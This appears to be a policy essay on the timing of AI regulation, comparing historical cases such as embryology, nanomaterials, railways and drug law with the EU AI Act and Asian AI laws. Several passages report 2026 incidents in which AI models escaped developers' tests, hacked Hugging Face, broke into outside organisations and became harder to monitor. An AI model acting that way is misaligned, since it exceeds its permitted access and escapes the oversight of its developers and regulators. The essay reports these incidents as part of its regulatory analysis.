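In 1978 Louise Brown became the first baby born through in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body. No British law dealt specifically with the technique or with research on the embryos it produced. In 1982 the government asked the philosopher Mary Warnock to lead a committee of inquiry. The health secretary Kenneth Clarke later told MPs that there was no wide public controversy at that point (Hansard, 1990). The committee could only advise. Its 1984 report recommended a statutory authority to license infertility treatment and embryo research, with no research on embryos older than 14 days.

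Parliament came close to banning the research instead. Most of the peers and MPs who spoke in the first debates on the report opposed the research. In February 1985 the Commons voted by 238 to 66 to advance a bill from the MP Enoch Powell that would have allowed embryos outside the body only to help a woman become pregnant. *The politics of human embryo research and the motivation to achieve PGD* (Theodosiou and Johnson, 2011) uses archives to show how this hostility alarmed scientists. By November 1984 officials at the Medical Research Council, which funded some of the work, were already discussing a licensing scheme with the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists. The officials believed that a government minister, worried about pressure for a moratorium, was about to make an urgent request for such a scheme.

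The two bodies founded the Voluntary Licensing Authority in March 1985, a month after the vote. AIM25, an archive catalogue, describes it as an interim measure. Clinics and laboratories applied to it for licences and it monitored their work, but it had no legal power to stop anyone who didn't apply. Its founders had some influence, though, since one funded research and the other was the doctors' professional body. By late 1989 it had renamed itself the Interim Licensing Authority, and the Lord Chancellor told peers that it had proved "fully competent" at regulating clinics (Hansard, 1989).

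Powell's bill never became law, and scientists used the time to change opinion by stressing that embryo research could help parents avoid passing on genetic disease. In an April 1985 poll, support for research rose from 32 to 51 percent when the question mentioned this benefit. Five days before the decisive Commons vote in 1990, a London hospital announced the first pregnancy after doctors had tested embryos for such a disease. Theodosiou and Johnson give the political fight much of the credit for that advance. Johnson was one of the campaigning scientists, but the votes support the broader point that opinion moved. The voluntary stage affected the law's content as well as its timing, since Parliament might well have banned research that it later chose to license if it had made its final decision in February 1985.

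The government banned commercial surrogacy agencies in 1985, because nearly everyone agreed on that, while it consulted on the rest. Its 1989 bill then offered Parliament two versions of the clause on embryo research, one permitting it and one forbidding it. Under either version, a new statutory authority would license treatment and the storage of embryos, so the hardest moral question could not block the creation of the regulator. Drafters of an AI bill could do the same with a disputed power, such as the power to require approval before release.

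The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act became law in November 1990, and the new authority was due to take up its full powers on August 1, 1991 (Hansard, 1991). No disaster had forced Parliament to act. Clarke told MPs that many researchers wanted legislation "so that everyone knows exactly what is allowed". Without legislation, each researcher could legally decide when to stop, and another hostile bill could appear in any session.

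### Nanomaterials in Britain and the United States

Engineered nanomaterials have structures roughly 1 to 100 billionths of a metre across. A substance at this scale can be stronger or more reactive than in larger pieces, and may be harmful in different ways. Britain's environment department wrote that there was "very little evidence" for judging those risks (Defra 2006), so it invited companies and researchers to send in what they knew under a voluntary scheme that ran from September 2006 to September 2008.

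Few organisations joined the UK environment department's voluntary reporting scheme for nanomaterials, although the minister responsible had called it critical that as many as possible take part (Chemistry World, *UK Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs launches voluntary reporting scheme*). By May 2008 the department had received nine submissions, none of them in the latest quarter (Bergeson, 2008, *DEFRA Posts Sixth Quarterly Report on the Voluntary Reporting Scheme*). The total later reached at least 11. Britain did not follow the scheme with a compulsory one, and specific duties to report on nanomaterials came in 2020, through European Union chemicals law.

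The EPA made a greater effort with its own scheme, which opened in January 2008. It contacted more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations before and during the scheme, and asked for existing data within six months. The EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009) gives the results.

| | By the deadline in July 2008 | By December 8, 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies and associations that sent data | 16 | 29 |
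| Nanomaterials covered | 91 | 123 |
| Companies that agreed to help produce new test data | 1 | 4 |

The EPA called the scheme a success, and it did help officials learn which safety practices companies used and discover several companies that should already have notified the agency about new chemicals. But the submissions left out about 90 percent of the nanomaterials probably on sale, and many lacked the data on hazards and exposure that the agency most needed. The report concluded that most companies were "not inclined to voluntarily test" their materials, and said the EPA would consider using its legal powers.

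The EPA had reached this conclusion within a year and did not need a new law to act on it, because the Toxic Substances Control Act already let it demand information from manufacturers. Yet it did not propose a reporting rule until April 2015 or publish the final one until January 2017, after what Arnold & Porter's *EPA Issues Final Rule Requiring Reporting on Nanoscale Substances* (2017) describes as "an outpouring of public comment" and scrutiny by the White House budget office. The agency then postponed the start from May to August. It took longer to use powers it already had than Parliament took to settle the status of the human embryo. This counts against the assumption, often made by proponents of giving an AI agency broad powers, that such an agency will move faster than a legislature.

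According to EPA, the rule only required companies to report once the exposure and safety information they already had. So after nine years, the second stage made disclosure compulsory but did not set a safety standard.

However, some binding controls had existed all along. Companies had to notify the EPA before making a chemical that the law classed as new, and between 2005 and early 2009 the agency reviewed more than fifty such notices for nanomaterials. It sometimes limited a material's use or required gloves and respirators. The slow progress on older chemicals may also have been reasonable, because in 2009 the EPA had found nothing in the voluntary submissions that called for action to prevent an unreasonable risk.

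### Railways and the power of publicity

Massachusetts created a board of three railway commissioners in 1869. Its leading member, Charles Francis Adams Jr., wrote that the commissioners "have no power, except to recommend and report", according to American Heritage. They could advise a railway to repair a bridge or lower a fare, but if it refused, they could only say so in public. Adams compared the board to a lens that focused the "scattered and powerless rays of public opinion" on a company.

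He slightly understated the board's powers. Railways had to give the board any information it asked for about their condition and management, including contracts. The board inspected every line at least once a year, investigated every fatal accident and reported lawbreakers to the attorney general. In these respects it had more power than the UK AI Security Institute, which cannot demand documents from a developer.

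The best account of the board's first decade is Crafts's *State Railroad Commissions*, which the trade paper *Railroad Gazette* published in 1883. Crafts says railways complied promptly with nearly all of the board's decisions on complaints, which is probably generous, since he was writing for a railway audience and plainly admired the board. His explanation for the compliance is more useful. He says the legislature had an undisputed right to control railways and could turn any ignored recommendation into law, and that the more prudent railway managers had accepted the board in the first place because they feared that defeating it would lead to something stricter.

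In 1871 a collision at Revere, near Boston, killed about thirty people. The state's railways barely used the telegraph, and their signals were crude. The board investigated, then pressed all the companies to adopt better brakes, signals and rules. Its advice was not compulsory, but the disaster led companies to act on it. The railway responsible replaced its management and made every improvement the board recommended, and others followed gradually.

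The board's first large gain in legal power came from a problem with its data. Railways kept their accounts so differently that Crafts called comparing them "absurd". The board asked for a uniform system, and within its first ten years the legislature let it impose one. Control over prices took much longer. According to SNAC's *Massachusetts. Board of Railroad Commissioners*, the state strengthened the board's power to adjust rates in 1911, 42 years after founding it.

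The board's record gives some support to the view that a study agency will always look for more to do. Within two years, the board proposed that the state buy a railway and run it in competition with the private ones. Legislators refused, and the board eventually dropped the idea. It also advised legislators against fixing rates by law, although many people had expected it to recommend doing so.

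The federal government followed in 1887 with the Interstate Commerce Commission. The Supreme Court had ruled the previous October that states could not regulate rates on journeys across their borders, and Congress responded within four months. The new law required reasonable rates, banned various kinds of discrimination and made railways publish their prices. But the commission had to ask a court to enforce its orders. The Cato Institute (2015) notes that it could neither set rates nor suspend them during an investigation, and that judges consistently rejected its attempts to do so. In 1897 the Supreme Court confirmed that the commission had no power to set future rates. Congress gave it that power in the Hepburn Act of 1906, after years of complaints from farmers and merchants and a campaign by President Theodore Roosevelt. Under the act, it could set only a maximum rate, and only after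 someone complained.

Evidence led to binding safety rules six years after the commission was created, but it took 19 years to lead to binding price rules, perhaps because railways had much more money at stake in a fight over prices. The commission's early statistics showed that about 2,000 railway workers died on the job each year, many while coupling cars by hand. In 1893 Congress required automatic couplers and better brakes. It gave the railways until 1898 to comply, and the commission then extended the deadline to 1900.

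By 1884 Adams had changed sides and was a director of the Union Pacific railway. He wrote privately that an efficient federal board could work out whatever was necessary under almost any bill, because everything depended on who ran the board. Technology Liberation Front (2008), a blog critical of regulation, quotes the letter as evidence that railways wanted a commission they could influence. One letter cannot prove what a whole industry wanted, but it is a good reason to ask what a company expects to gain when it requests a regulator.

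### American medicines

Harvey Wiley, the chief chemist at the US Department of Agriculture, spent two decades studying adulterated food and campaigning for a federal law. Congress considered about a hundred food and drug bills between 1879 and 1906 before passing one. The 1906 act banned adulterated medicines and false labels, and made sellers disclose ingredients such as morphine and alcohol. For most drugs it was mainly a disclosure law, because a company could sell a dangerous medicine if it labelled the contents correctly. In 1911 the Supreme Court ruled that the act did not cover false promises of a cure. Congress banned such promises a year later, but only where prosecutors could prove that the seller intended to defraud.

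In 1901 contaminated diphtheria antitoxin killed 13 children in St. Louis, and in 1902 Congress required makers of vaccines and serums to hold a licence. Ordinary medicines had no comparable check until 1938.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began seeking a stronger law in 1933, but its bill made little progress for more than four years. In the autumn of 1937, a company dissolved a new antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, a poison, without testing the mixture on animals. The mixture killed more than 100 people, many of them children. The FDA could seize the product only because the company had called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol, and it did not. Within nine months, Congress passed the 1938 act, which required companies to give the FDA evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

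Under the 1938 act, an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA objected. When a company applied in 1960 to sell thalidomide, a sedative, the reviewer Frances Kelsey had to keep finding the application incomplete to prevent it from taking effect. The drug turned out to have caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. Under OpenAI's blueprint for federal testing, a developer could similarly go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline.

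Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating drug companies since 1959, mainly over prices, and by the summer of 1962 his colleagues had weakened his bill considerably. News of Kelsey's work broke in July. By October Congress had strengthened the bill and passed it, though without Kefauver's price controls. The law required proof that a drug works and the FDA's active approval before sale. It also tightened control over trials, because the company had already given thalidomide to more than a thousand American doctors to try on patients.

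### Threats, disasters and deadlines

| First stage | What it could do | Next binding step | Years between | Main cause of the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary Licensing Authority, 1985 | License those who applied | Compulsory licences, 1990 | Under 6 | Threat of a ban; researchers wanted certainty |
| British nanomaterials scheme, 2006 | Ask for data | No national reporting rule | None | None |
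| US nanomaterials scheme, 2008 | Ask for data | One-time compulsory report, 2017 | 9 | Gaps in the voluntary data |
| Massachusetts railway board, 1869 | Demand information, inspect and publish | Uniform accounts in the 1870s; stronger power over rates, 1911 | Under 10; 42 | Unusable accounts, for the first step |
| Interstate Commerce Commission, 1887 | Investigate and ask courts to enforce orders | Power to set maximum rates, 1906 | 19 | Defeats in court and anger among shippers |
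| US drug law, 1906 | Punish false labels and adulteration | Evidence of safety before sale, 1938 | 32 | More than 100 deaths |
| US drug law, 1938 | Block new drugs not shown to be safe | Proof that drugs work, 1962 | 24 | Thalidomide |

Congress acted fastest after disasters, but each time it already had a bill to work on. After the 1937 deaths it revived a four-year-old draft, and after thalidomide it passed a bill that had been close to failure. Without a draft, legislators might have taken much longer or passed something cruder. This is a good reason to write AI bills in detail even when they are unlikely to pass.

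Whatever bill is ready when a disaster happens can also shape the law that follows. Thalidomide was a safety failure, but the best-known part of the resulting law concerned whether drugs work. The rule was sensible, but nobody would have predicted it from the harm.

In the cases where nobody died, the industry's alternatives mattered most. Embryo researchers faced a ban, so a licence looked attractive. The prudent railway managers in Massachusetts reasoned the same way. Makers of nanomaterials could ignore two governments and lose almost nothing, and most did. A first stage therefore seems much more likely to lead to binding rules if companies expect to be worse off without a law than with one.

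AI companies now face threats too, including a growing set of state laws and another sudden use of export controls. But while embryo researchers could escape a possible ban only by accepting real oversight, AI companies might escape the state laws through a federal law that displaces them and requires little in return. The companies' wish for certainty could therefore lead either to binding rules or to fewer of them.

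The evidence for deadlines is limited. Under the SAFE AI Act draft, roughly, stronger rules would begin on a set date unless legislators intervened. None of these first stages had such a date. The EPA learned from other countries' schemes that voluntary reporting needs deadlines, but almost half of its own participants still reported late. The closest precedent is the 1893 railway law, in which Congress set the standard and the deadline for meeting it together. The railways got two extra years, but they did fit the equipment.

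### What four cases cannot settle

These cases are a small and biased sample. People remember embryology and medicines partly because strong regulators emerged, while committees that reported and disbanded left less trace. A fairer test would follow every technology that a government began to study in a given decade, such as the 1970s. The intervals also depend on what counts as a binding rule. For American medicines, the first binding rule dates from 1906 if the ban on false drug labels counts, but from 1962 if the rule must require proof of effectiveness.

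AI is changing faster than any of the four earlier technologies did. The British embryology scheme could run for more than five years because embryos developed the same way in 1990 as in 1985, so the proposed 14-day limit still made sense when Parliament adopted it. OpenAI's models mastered the AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test within a few releases. If Britain took as long to legislate after founding the institute as it did after founding the Voluntary Licensing Authority, it would pass an AI law in the summer of 2029.

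Harm from AI may also be harder to contain once it starts. In 1937 FDA inspectors tracked down most of the poisonous elixir bottle by bottle, but they could not have done the same with an AI model that people had downloaded and copied. Waiting for deaths to create political support is a bad plan for any technology, and it is worse for AI because the first disaster might be very large.

Thalidomide offers a more hopeful precedent. The United States largely escaped the harm because one official had the power to hold back the drug, and Congress strengthened the law anyway. But Americans could see the injured children in Europe, and the AI incidents of summer 2026 left no victims as visible. It is not clear that a narrow escape alone would lead Congress to act.

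## Do rules written early hold up? The European Union and East Asia

The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024 without waiting for a disaster or near miss, two years before the public learned of AI models escaping from their developers' tests. South Korea passed a broad AI law later that year, and China had been issuing binding rules since 2022. Critics of early legislation expect such laws to address the wrong dangers or become outdated before they take effect. The EU's rules for frontier models took effect on schedule. Its postponement of a large part of the Act seems to support the critics, but that part covers particular uses of AI, such as hiring and exam marking.

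### A law written around uses

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The draft worked like product safety law, so the duties attached to an AI system depended on its purpose. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk. The law bans practices at the top level, such as social scoring and emotion recognition at work. High-risk uses, such as sorting job applications or deciding who gets a loan, are legal but come with duties to manage risks, keep records and allow human oversight. Chatbots and deepfakes have to be recognisable as AI, and most other uses carry no new duties.

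This scheme assumes that a developer knows what its product is for. A large language model can sort job applications, write poems or help with a cyberattack, so it doesn't belong at any one level. Governments had noticed the problem by late 2021, but they were still treating it as minor when OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Six days later they agreed on a position that would have extended the high-risk rules to general-purpose systems and left the specifics for later. The European Parliament went further in June 2023 and proposed separate duties for the developers of the underlying models.

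The new duties nearly prevented the law from passing. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy, partly to protect young European companies such as Mistral, opposed binding rules for these models and proposed codes of conduct with no penalties at first. The compromise reached that December kept the duties in the statute but stated them in general terms, leaving the detail to a code of practice.

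This episode is good evidence that early drafts can go wrong. A text less than two years old did not properly cover the most important AI product of the decade. If the EU had finished the law in 2022, it would have had to amend it almost immediately. But negotiators already had a bill to work from, and they fixed it in about a year. The US Congress, which had no such bill, still had not passed a frontier AI law three years later.

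### The layer for general-purpose models

The finished Act regulates uses and models separately. If a company builds a tool on top of an OpenAI model to sort job applications, OpenAI has duties for the model and the company has duties for the tool.

Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a smaller model because of its abilities or number of users, and can change the threshold without a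 new law. This flexibility has already become useful, because very few models had passed 10^25 when negotiators chose the figure in 2023, but the research group Epoch AI counted more than 30 by mid-2025.

The AI Office, founded in 2024 as part of the Commission, enforces the rules on models across the EU. National authorities in the 27 member states enforce most of the rules on uses.

### How the code of practice fills in the duties

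The statute requires developers to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks but doesn't specify how. Independent experts wrote a code of practice that does specify this, with comments from more than a thousand participants. They published it in July 2025, about ten weeks late and three weeks before the duties began. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

| Duty in the Act | What the safety chapter adds |
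|---|---|
| Assess and reduce systemic risks | Always cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and decide in advance how much risk is acceptable |
| Evaluate the model | Also use independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions, and send the AI Office a report before release |
| Report serious incidents "without undue delay" | Send a first report within 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm |

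The code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that doesn't sign still has the statutory duties and must find another way to show that it meets them. Signing does not prove compliance, since the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, notes that such codes have "limited legal effect".

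The code's list of four risks has held up well. The experts included loss of control a year before OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face. The code's five-day deadline would plausibly apply to a breach like that, though California's law did not cover it. In this case, a general statutory duty with details that experts can revise worked better than a precise legal definition.

### The timetable before and after the Digital Omnibus

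The Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, but *Article 113, EU AI Act* scheduled its duties to begin in steps over three years. The Digital Omnibus on AI, the regulation that changed these dates, took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the high-risk rules were due to start.

| Rules | Start date as enacted | Start date now |
|---|---|---|
| First eight banned practices | February 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
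| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |
| Transparency for chatbots and deepfakes | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged, but generators already on sale had until December 2, 2026 to add machine-readable marks |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
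| Ban on AI that makes child abuse images or sexual images of real people without consent | None | December 2, 2026 |

The rules on high-risk uses, which had the longest preparation, slipped by 12 to 16 months. The rules on models started on time, although negotiators had added them late and in a hurry. The two sets of rules depended on different people. For high-risk uses, private European standards bodies had to write technical standards, 27 governments had to set up authorities, and a very large number of companies had to comply. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission who their contact point would be, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The rules on models needed one code, one office and cooperation from a few dozen developers.

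The model rules also applied for a year before anyone could fine companies for breaking them. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission planned to rely in the meantime on alerts from a panel of independent scientists.

That year left the EU dependent on Anthropic's goodwill for access when the company's Mythos model alarmed security officials in the spring of 2026. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI approached the Commission on its own initiative, while cooperation with Anthropic was more difficult. The EU had a binding law by then but was in much the same position as Britain.

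### Enforcement since August 2026

Since August 2 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model, order changes and have a model withdrawn from the EU market. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, far more than California's SB 53 allows. But the Act doesn't require developers to get the Commission's approval before releasing a model.

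The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that more than 30 companies had to explain how they follow EU copyright rules, and that some developers of the most advanced models also received questions about safety. Officials asked how these developers stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor models after release. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send a second one and then fine the company.

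OpenAI and Anthropic attracted the most attention. OpenAI had hacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked the two companies in November how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The Commission was still assessing the replies in early December, and formal investigations could open that month, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies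 as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Four months of letters are already more than California or Britain could have required, though they may look timid. The AI Office is also small, with just over 140 staff in June, about 40 of them working on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The UK AI Security Institute has a much larger technical team.

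A bigger problem is that the Act may not cover the incidents at all. Its rules apply to companies that put a model on the EU market, and it exempts research, testing and development before that point. Lawyers quoted by Constantin think this exempts the companies' internal tests. The Commission can answer that the Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to deal with risks from a model's "development" as well as its sale and use. OpenAI may also find the exemption harder to claim for its flagship model Sol, one of the two that escaped, if the company was already selling a version.

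If the lawyers are right, this will be the clearest case of an early AI law failing to work as intended. In 2023 it was reasonable to assume that a model could do little damage before its release, so the drafters exempted research from regulation. Since then, some of the most alarming incidents have happened during developers' own tests.

The law also relies heavily on what companies say about themselves. Three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, complained in an open letter that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. According to Uuk, they asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results, and to follow up its requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary.

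### China's narrow rules

China regulated one kind of AI at a time. Rules for recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022, followed by rules for deepfakes in January 2023. The government published draft rules for chatbots and other generative AI in April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT appeared. The final version took effect that August, while the EU was still negotiating its Act.

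Regulators softened the chatbot rules between the draft and the final version. The draft made developers responsible for the truth and accuracy of their training data, which nobody training on much of the internet could guarantee. Under the final version, developers must take effective steps to improve the data's quality, and models that a company doesn't offer to the public are exempt. The final version's title calls the measures "interim". Narrow rules are easier to correct this way, although a government that faces no elections or hostile courts can also correct its rules more easily than most.

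A company that offers the public a chatbot capable of influencing opinion must pass a security assessment and file the service with the authorities, which in practice means getting approval before launch. Under a 2024 technical standard, developers should prepare at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of a sample of answers should be acceptable. By the end of March 2025, regulators had accepted 346 services.

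China checks models before release, and Chinese companies now make the best open-weight models. This is some evidence that a government can do this without stopping an industry from growing. But the checks mainly concern what a chatbot says, including whether it undermines "core socialist values". A model could pass them and still be very good at hacking. They also would not have covered escapes from internal tests like those in the summer of 2026.

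### South Korea and Japan

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on January 22, 2026. It requires companies to tell users when they are dealing with generative AI and to manage the risks of "high-impact" uses in areas such as health and hiring. Developers of models trained with at least 10^26 operations must also assess and reduce risks and prepare for safety incidents.

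South Korea's science ministry promised not to fine anyone for at least the first year. It can investigate and order a company to stop or correct a violation, but the maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. That is trivial for OpenAI or Google, so the grace period mostly protects small Korean companies.

Korea postponed the penalties, whereas the EU postponed the high-risk duties themselves. During a grace period on fines, companies have to start complying, so officials can find out which duties are unclear before fining anyone. By delaying the duties, the EU gave up much of that information.

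Japan's law, passed in May 2025, is closer to the study-first position. It created a headquarters led by the prime minister to coordinate AI policy, and it requires the government to investigate cases where AI harms people's rights and to issue guidance. Companies have a duty to cooperate, but the law has no penalties. Japan relies on existing laws to address harms.

A scandal in January 2026 tested several of these approaches. Users of xAI's chatbot Grok were making sexual images of real people without their consent. Japan's Cabinet Office asked the social network X, which hosts Grok, to improve its safeguards, but the new law gave it no power to fine X for refusing. X tightened the chatbot's limits that month under pressure from many governments, so Japan's request may have helped a little. The EU used the Digital Omnibus, already before its legislators, to ban AI systems of this kind starting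 in December. Because the EU already had an AI law, it could more easily add a new rule once the harm was clear.

| | What came first | What binds now | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Bans on certain practices, then duties for model developers | Bans, model duties and transparency rules; high-risk rules from December 2027 | The Commission, after a model reaches the EU market |
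| South Korea | One broad law, with fines postponed | Transparency duties, and risk management for high-impact uses and the largest models | The science ministry, by ordering a company to stop a violation |
| Japan | Coordination and study | A duty to cooperate, with no penalty | Nobody under the 2025 law |
| China | Narrow rules for recommendation algorithms | Filing, security assessments, labels and content rules for public services | The internet regulator, before or after launch |

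### Did the law come too early, or did the delay come from its opponents?

In the amending regulation, the EU attributes its postponement of the high-risk rules to delays in preparing standards and setting up national authorities, which made the burden of complying "heavier than expected". It does not say that the Act regulates the wrong uses. The official account therefore supports a narrow version of the claim that the law came too early, that two years was not long enough to prepare standards and inspectors, which a law passed in 2030 would also need.

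Standards for an AI system's accuracy or robustness may have been late because experts don't yet agree on how to measure them. If so, legislators promised more technical detail than the science could support, and more diligent committees would not have helped much.

The other reading is that the staged dates gave opponents two years to weaken a law they had failed to stop. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. A Commission spokesman ruled it out the next day. In September the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, still opposed a delay but stressed that the standards had to be ready, according to MLex's *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters*. Two months later the Commission proposed the postponement. The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, presented the final law as part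 of a wider campaign to cut regulation and make Europe more competitive.

Late standards also can't explain some of the other changes. The Act originally required companies to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they need only take measures to support that understanding. The Digital Omnibus also removed machinery from the Act's direct scope and left the equivalent rules to separate legislation on machines.

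But the companies had also asked for a pause on the model rules, and those went ahead. The same regulation added a new ban and gave the AI Office more authority over products that developers build on their own models. Lobbying seems to have worked best where preparations were already going badly, so both readings are probably partly right.

The European Commission first proposed delaying the high-risk rules until six months after it confirmed that standards and guidance were ready, or twelve months after for AI inside products, with final deadlines in December 2027 and August 2028. Parliament and the national governments dropped the readiness test and kept only the final deadlines. This gave companies certainty, but the rules can no longer start early if the standards are finished sooner.

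The next deadline, in December 2027, will still help explain the delays. If the standards are ready well before then and the EU postpones the rules again, politics would be the better explanation. If the standards are late again, despite 16 extra months, the problem is more likely to be the science or the way the EU writes standards. The Commission could make this test more useful now by publishing which standard is missing for each postponed duty and when it is expected. Postponing a duty that needs no standard would be evidence of lobbying.

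Testing whether the Act covers the right uses will take longer. Once national authorities receive complaints and incident reports, researchers could compare the harms people suffer with the Act's list of high-risk uses. If most serious harms come from uses that aren't on the list, the drafters wrote the list too soon. South Korea may provide an earlier comparison, because its grace period on fines could end in 2027. Its law depends less on outside standards than the EU's high-risk rules do, so if Korean ministers extend the grace period anyway, that would suggest that postponing any penalty makes another postponement more likely.

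## What waiting costs and what acting early costs

When the European Union postponed its rules for high-risk AI, companies avoided compliance costs for up to 16 months, but job applicants and borrowers went without the rules' protection for just as long. Any government deciding when to regulate AI faces a similar trade-off, without knowing how dangerous the technology will turn out to be. Economists have studied this kind of decision since the 1970s, mostly for wilderness and pollution, and a few have recently applied that work to AI.

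### Option value

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered wild land proposed for development. Developing it is irreversible, but people who wait can still build in a few years, when they will know more about what the wild land is worth. They showed that this chance to learn makes preserving the land more valuable than a simple sum of expected costs and benefits suggests. Economists call the extra value quasi-option value, often shortened to option value.

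Suppose a dam would bring a net gain of 60 if the valley it floods is ordinary and a net loss of 40 if the valley holds something precious. The two cases are equally likely, so building today has an expected value of 10 and looks worthwhile. But if the government will know in a year which kind of valley it is, and the delay loses 5, waiting has an expected value of 25, because the government builds only if the valley is ordinary.

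According to the OECD, the argument for waiting requires uncertainty, an irreversible choice and an opportunity to learn. *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, a 2026 study of how firms should adopt AI, repeats a caution from investment research that waiting is a real option only if the decision-maker can credibly act later, faces limited losses in the meantime, and will still have a meaningful decision to make. A government waiting to regulate frontier AI can't be sure of meeting any of these conditions. The losses could be enormous, and companies may by then be powerful enough to block a law.

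### Harms and rules can both be irreversible

People on opposite sides of the AI debate can both argue for delaying decisions that are hard to reverse. Someone who sees a new regulator as permanent will want to delay creating one, while someone who sees the release of a dangerous model as permanent will want to delay allowing it. The OECD notes that both policy costs and lost benefits can be irreversible. *Uncertainty over Uncertainty in Environmental Policy Adoption* (2023) models this conflict for pollution, where a government can't recover the money a regulation costs or undo the damage that an earlier regulation would have avoided.

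For AI, the answer depends on the harm. A company can withdraw a model it hosts, but not one that people have downloaded. An employer can usually replace a bad hiring tool, although that doesn't help the people the tool has already rejected. The theory therefore supports early rules much more strongly for open releases of very dangerous models than for most office software.

Rules also vary in how far their effects can be reversed. Nobody can recover the money companies spend on compliance or the months patients lose when a rule delays a medicine. But legislators can undo at least some early mistakes quickly when industry wants them to. The EU, for example, postponed its rules for high-risk AI within about eight months of the Commission proposing the delay. An expiry date makes a mistaken rule easier to undo.

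### The case for slow adoption

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Acemoglu and Lensman ask how quickly an economy should adopt a powerful technology that may be dangerous. In their model, every industry starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. If the new one is dangerous, a disaster will happen at an unpredictable time, and some of the industries using it will be unable to switch back. The damage is proportional to the technology's capability, because people can do more harm with a better tool.

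An ideal planner would let an industry switch to the new technology once the extra output exceeds the expected loss. The expected loss is the chance that the technology is dangerous, times the rate of disasters if it is, times the chance that the industry gets stuck with it, times the total loss if that happens. Each year without a disaster makes the planner more confident that the technology is safe, so the planner should let the least risky industries switch first and the rest later, at a pace that eventually increases.

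Acemoglu and Lensman give an example in which the technology has a 20 percent chance of being dangerous and, if it is, a disaster takes an average of 20 years to occur. Half of the industries using the technology would then be unable to stop, with damage of one to five times their output. After 20 years without a disaster, the planner would put the chance that the technology is dangerous at about 8 percent. Full adoption would take about 40 years if the technology raised yearly growth from 2 to 2.6 percent, and almost 60 years if it raised growth to 3.8 percent.

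A faster-growing technology should spread more slowly for two reasons. The possible damage also grows faster, and when future gains are very large, an irreversible disaster would lose far more than a short delay. But industries where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output should adopt a faster-growing technology sooner.

Private firms would adopt the technology too quickly in this model because they bear only part of the harm. Acemoglu and Lensman would correct this with taxes that differ by industry or, where that is impractical, by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous industries until the risk has fallen. They see this as support for the EU's approach of regulating AI according to its use.

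The authors call the model a first attempt and urge caution, so nobody should read 40 or 60 years as a forecast. The model also fits frontier development badly because its planner learns about a single fixed fact, whether the technology is dangerous, while developers release a new AI model every few months. A year without incidents from the old AI models is therefore weaker evidence about the next one than it would be if the technology stayed the same.

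### Learning by using AI

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger as time passes, however little they use the technology. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, noted that Arrow and Fisher also derived their result for this kind of learning. Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, calls it "lab learning" and thinks it is the wrong assumption for many harms from AI. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) shows what changes if people can discover harm only by using AI, and are more likely to discover it when AI is used more widely.

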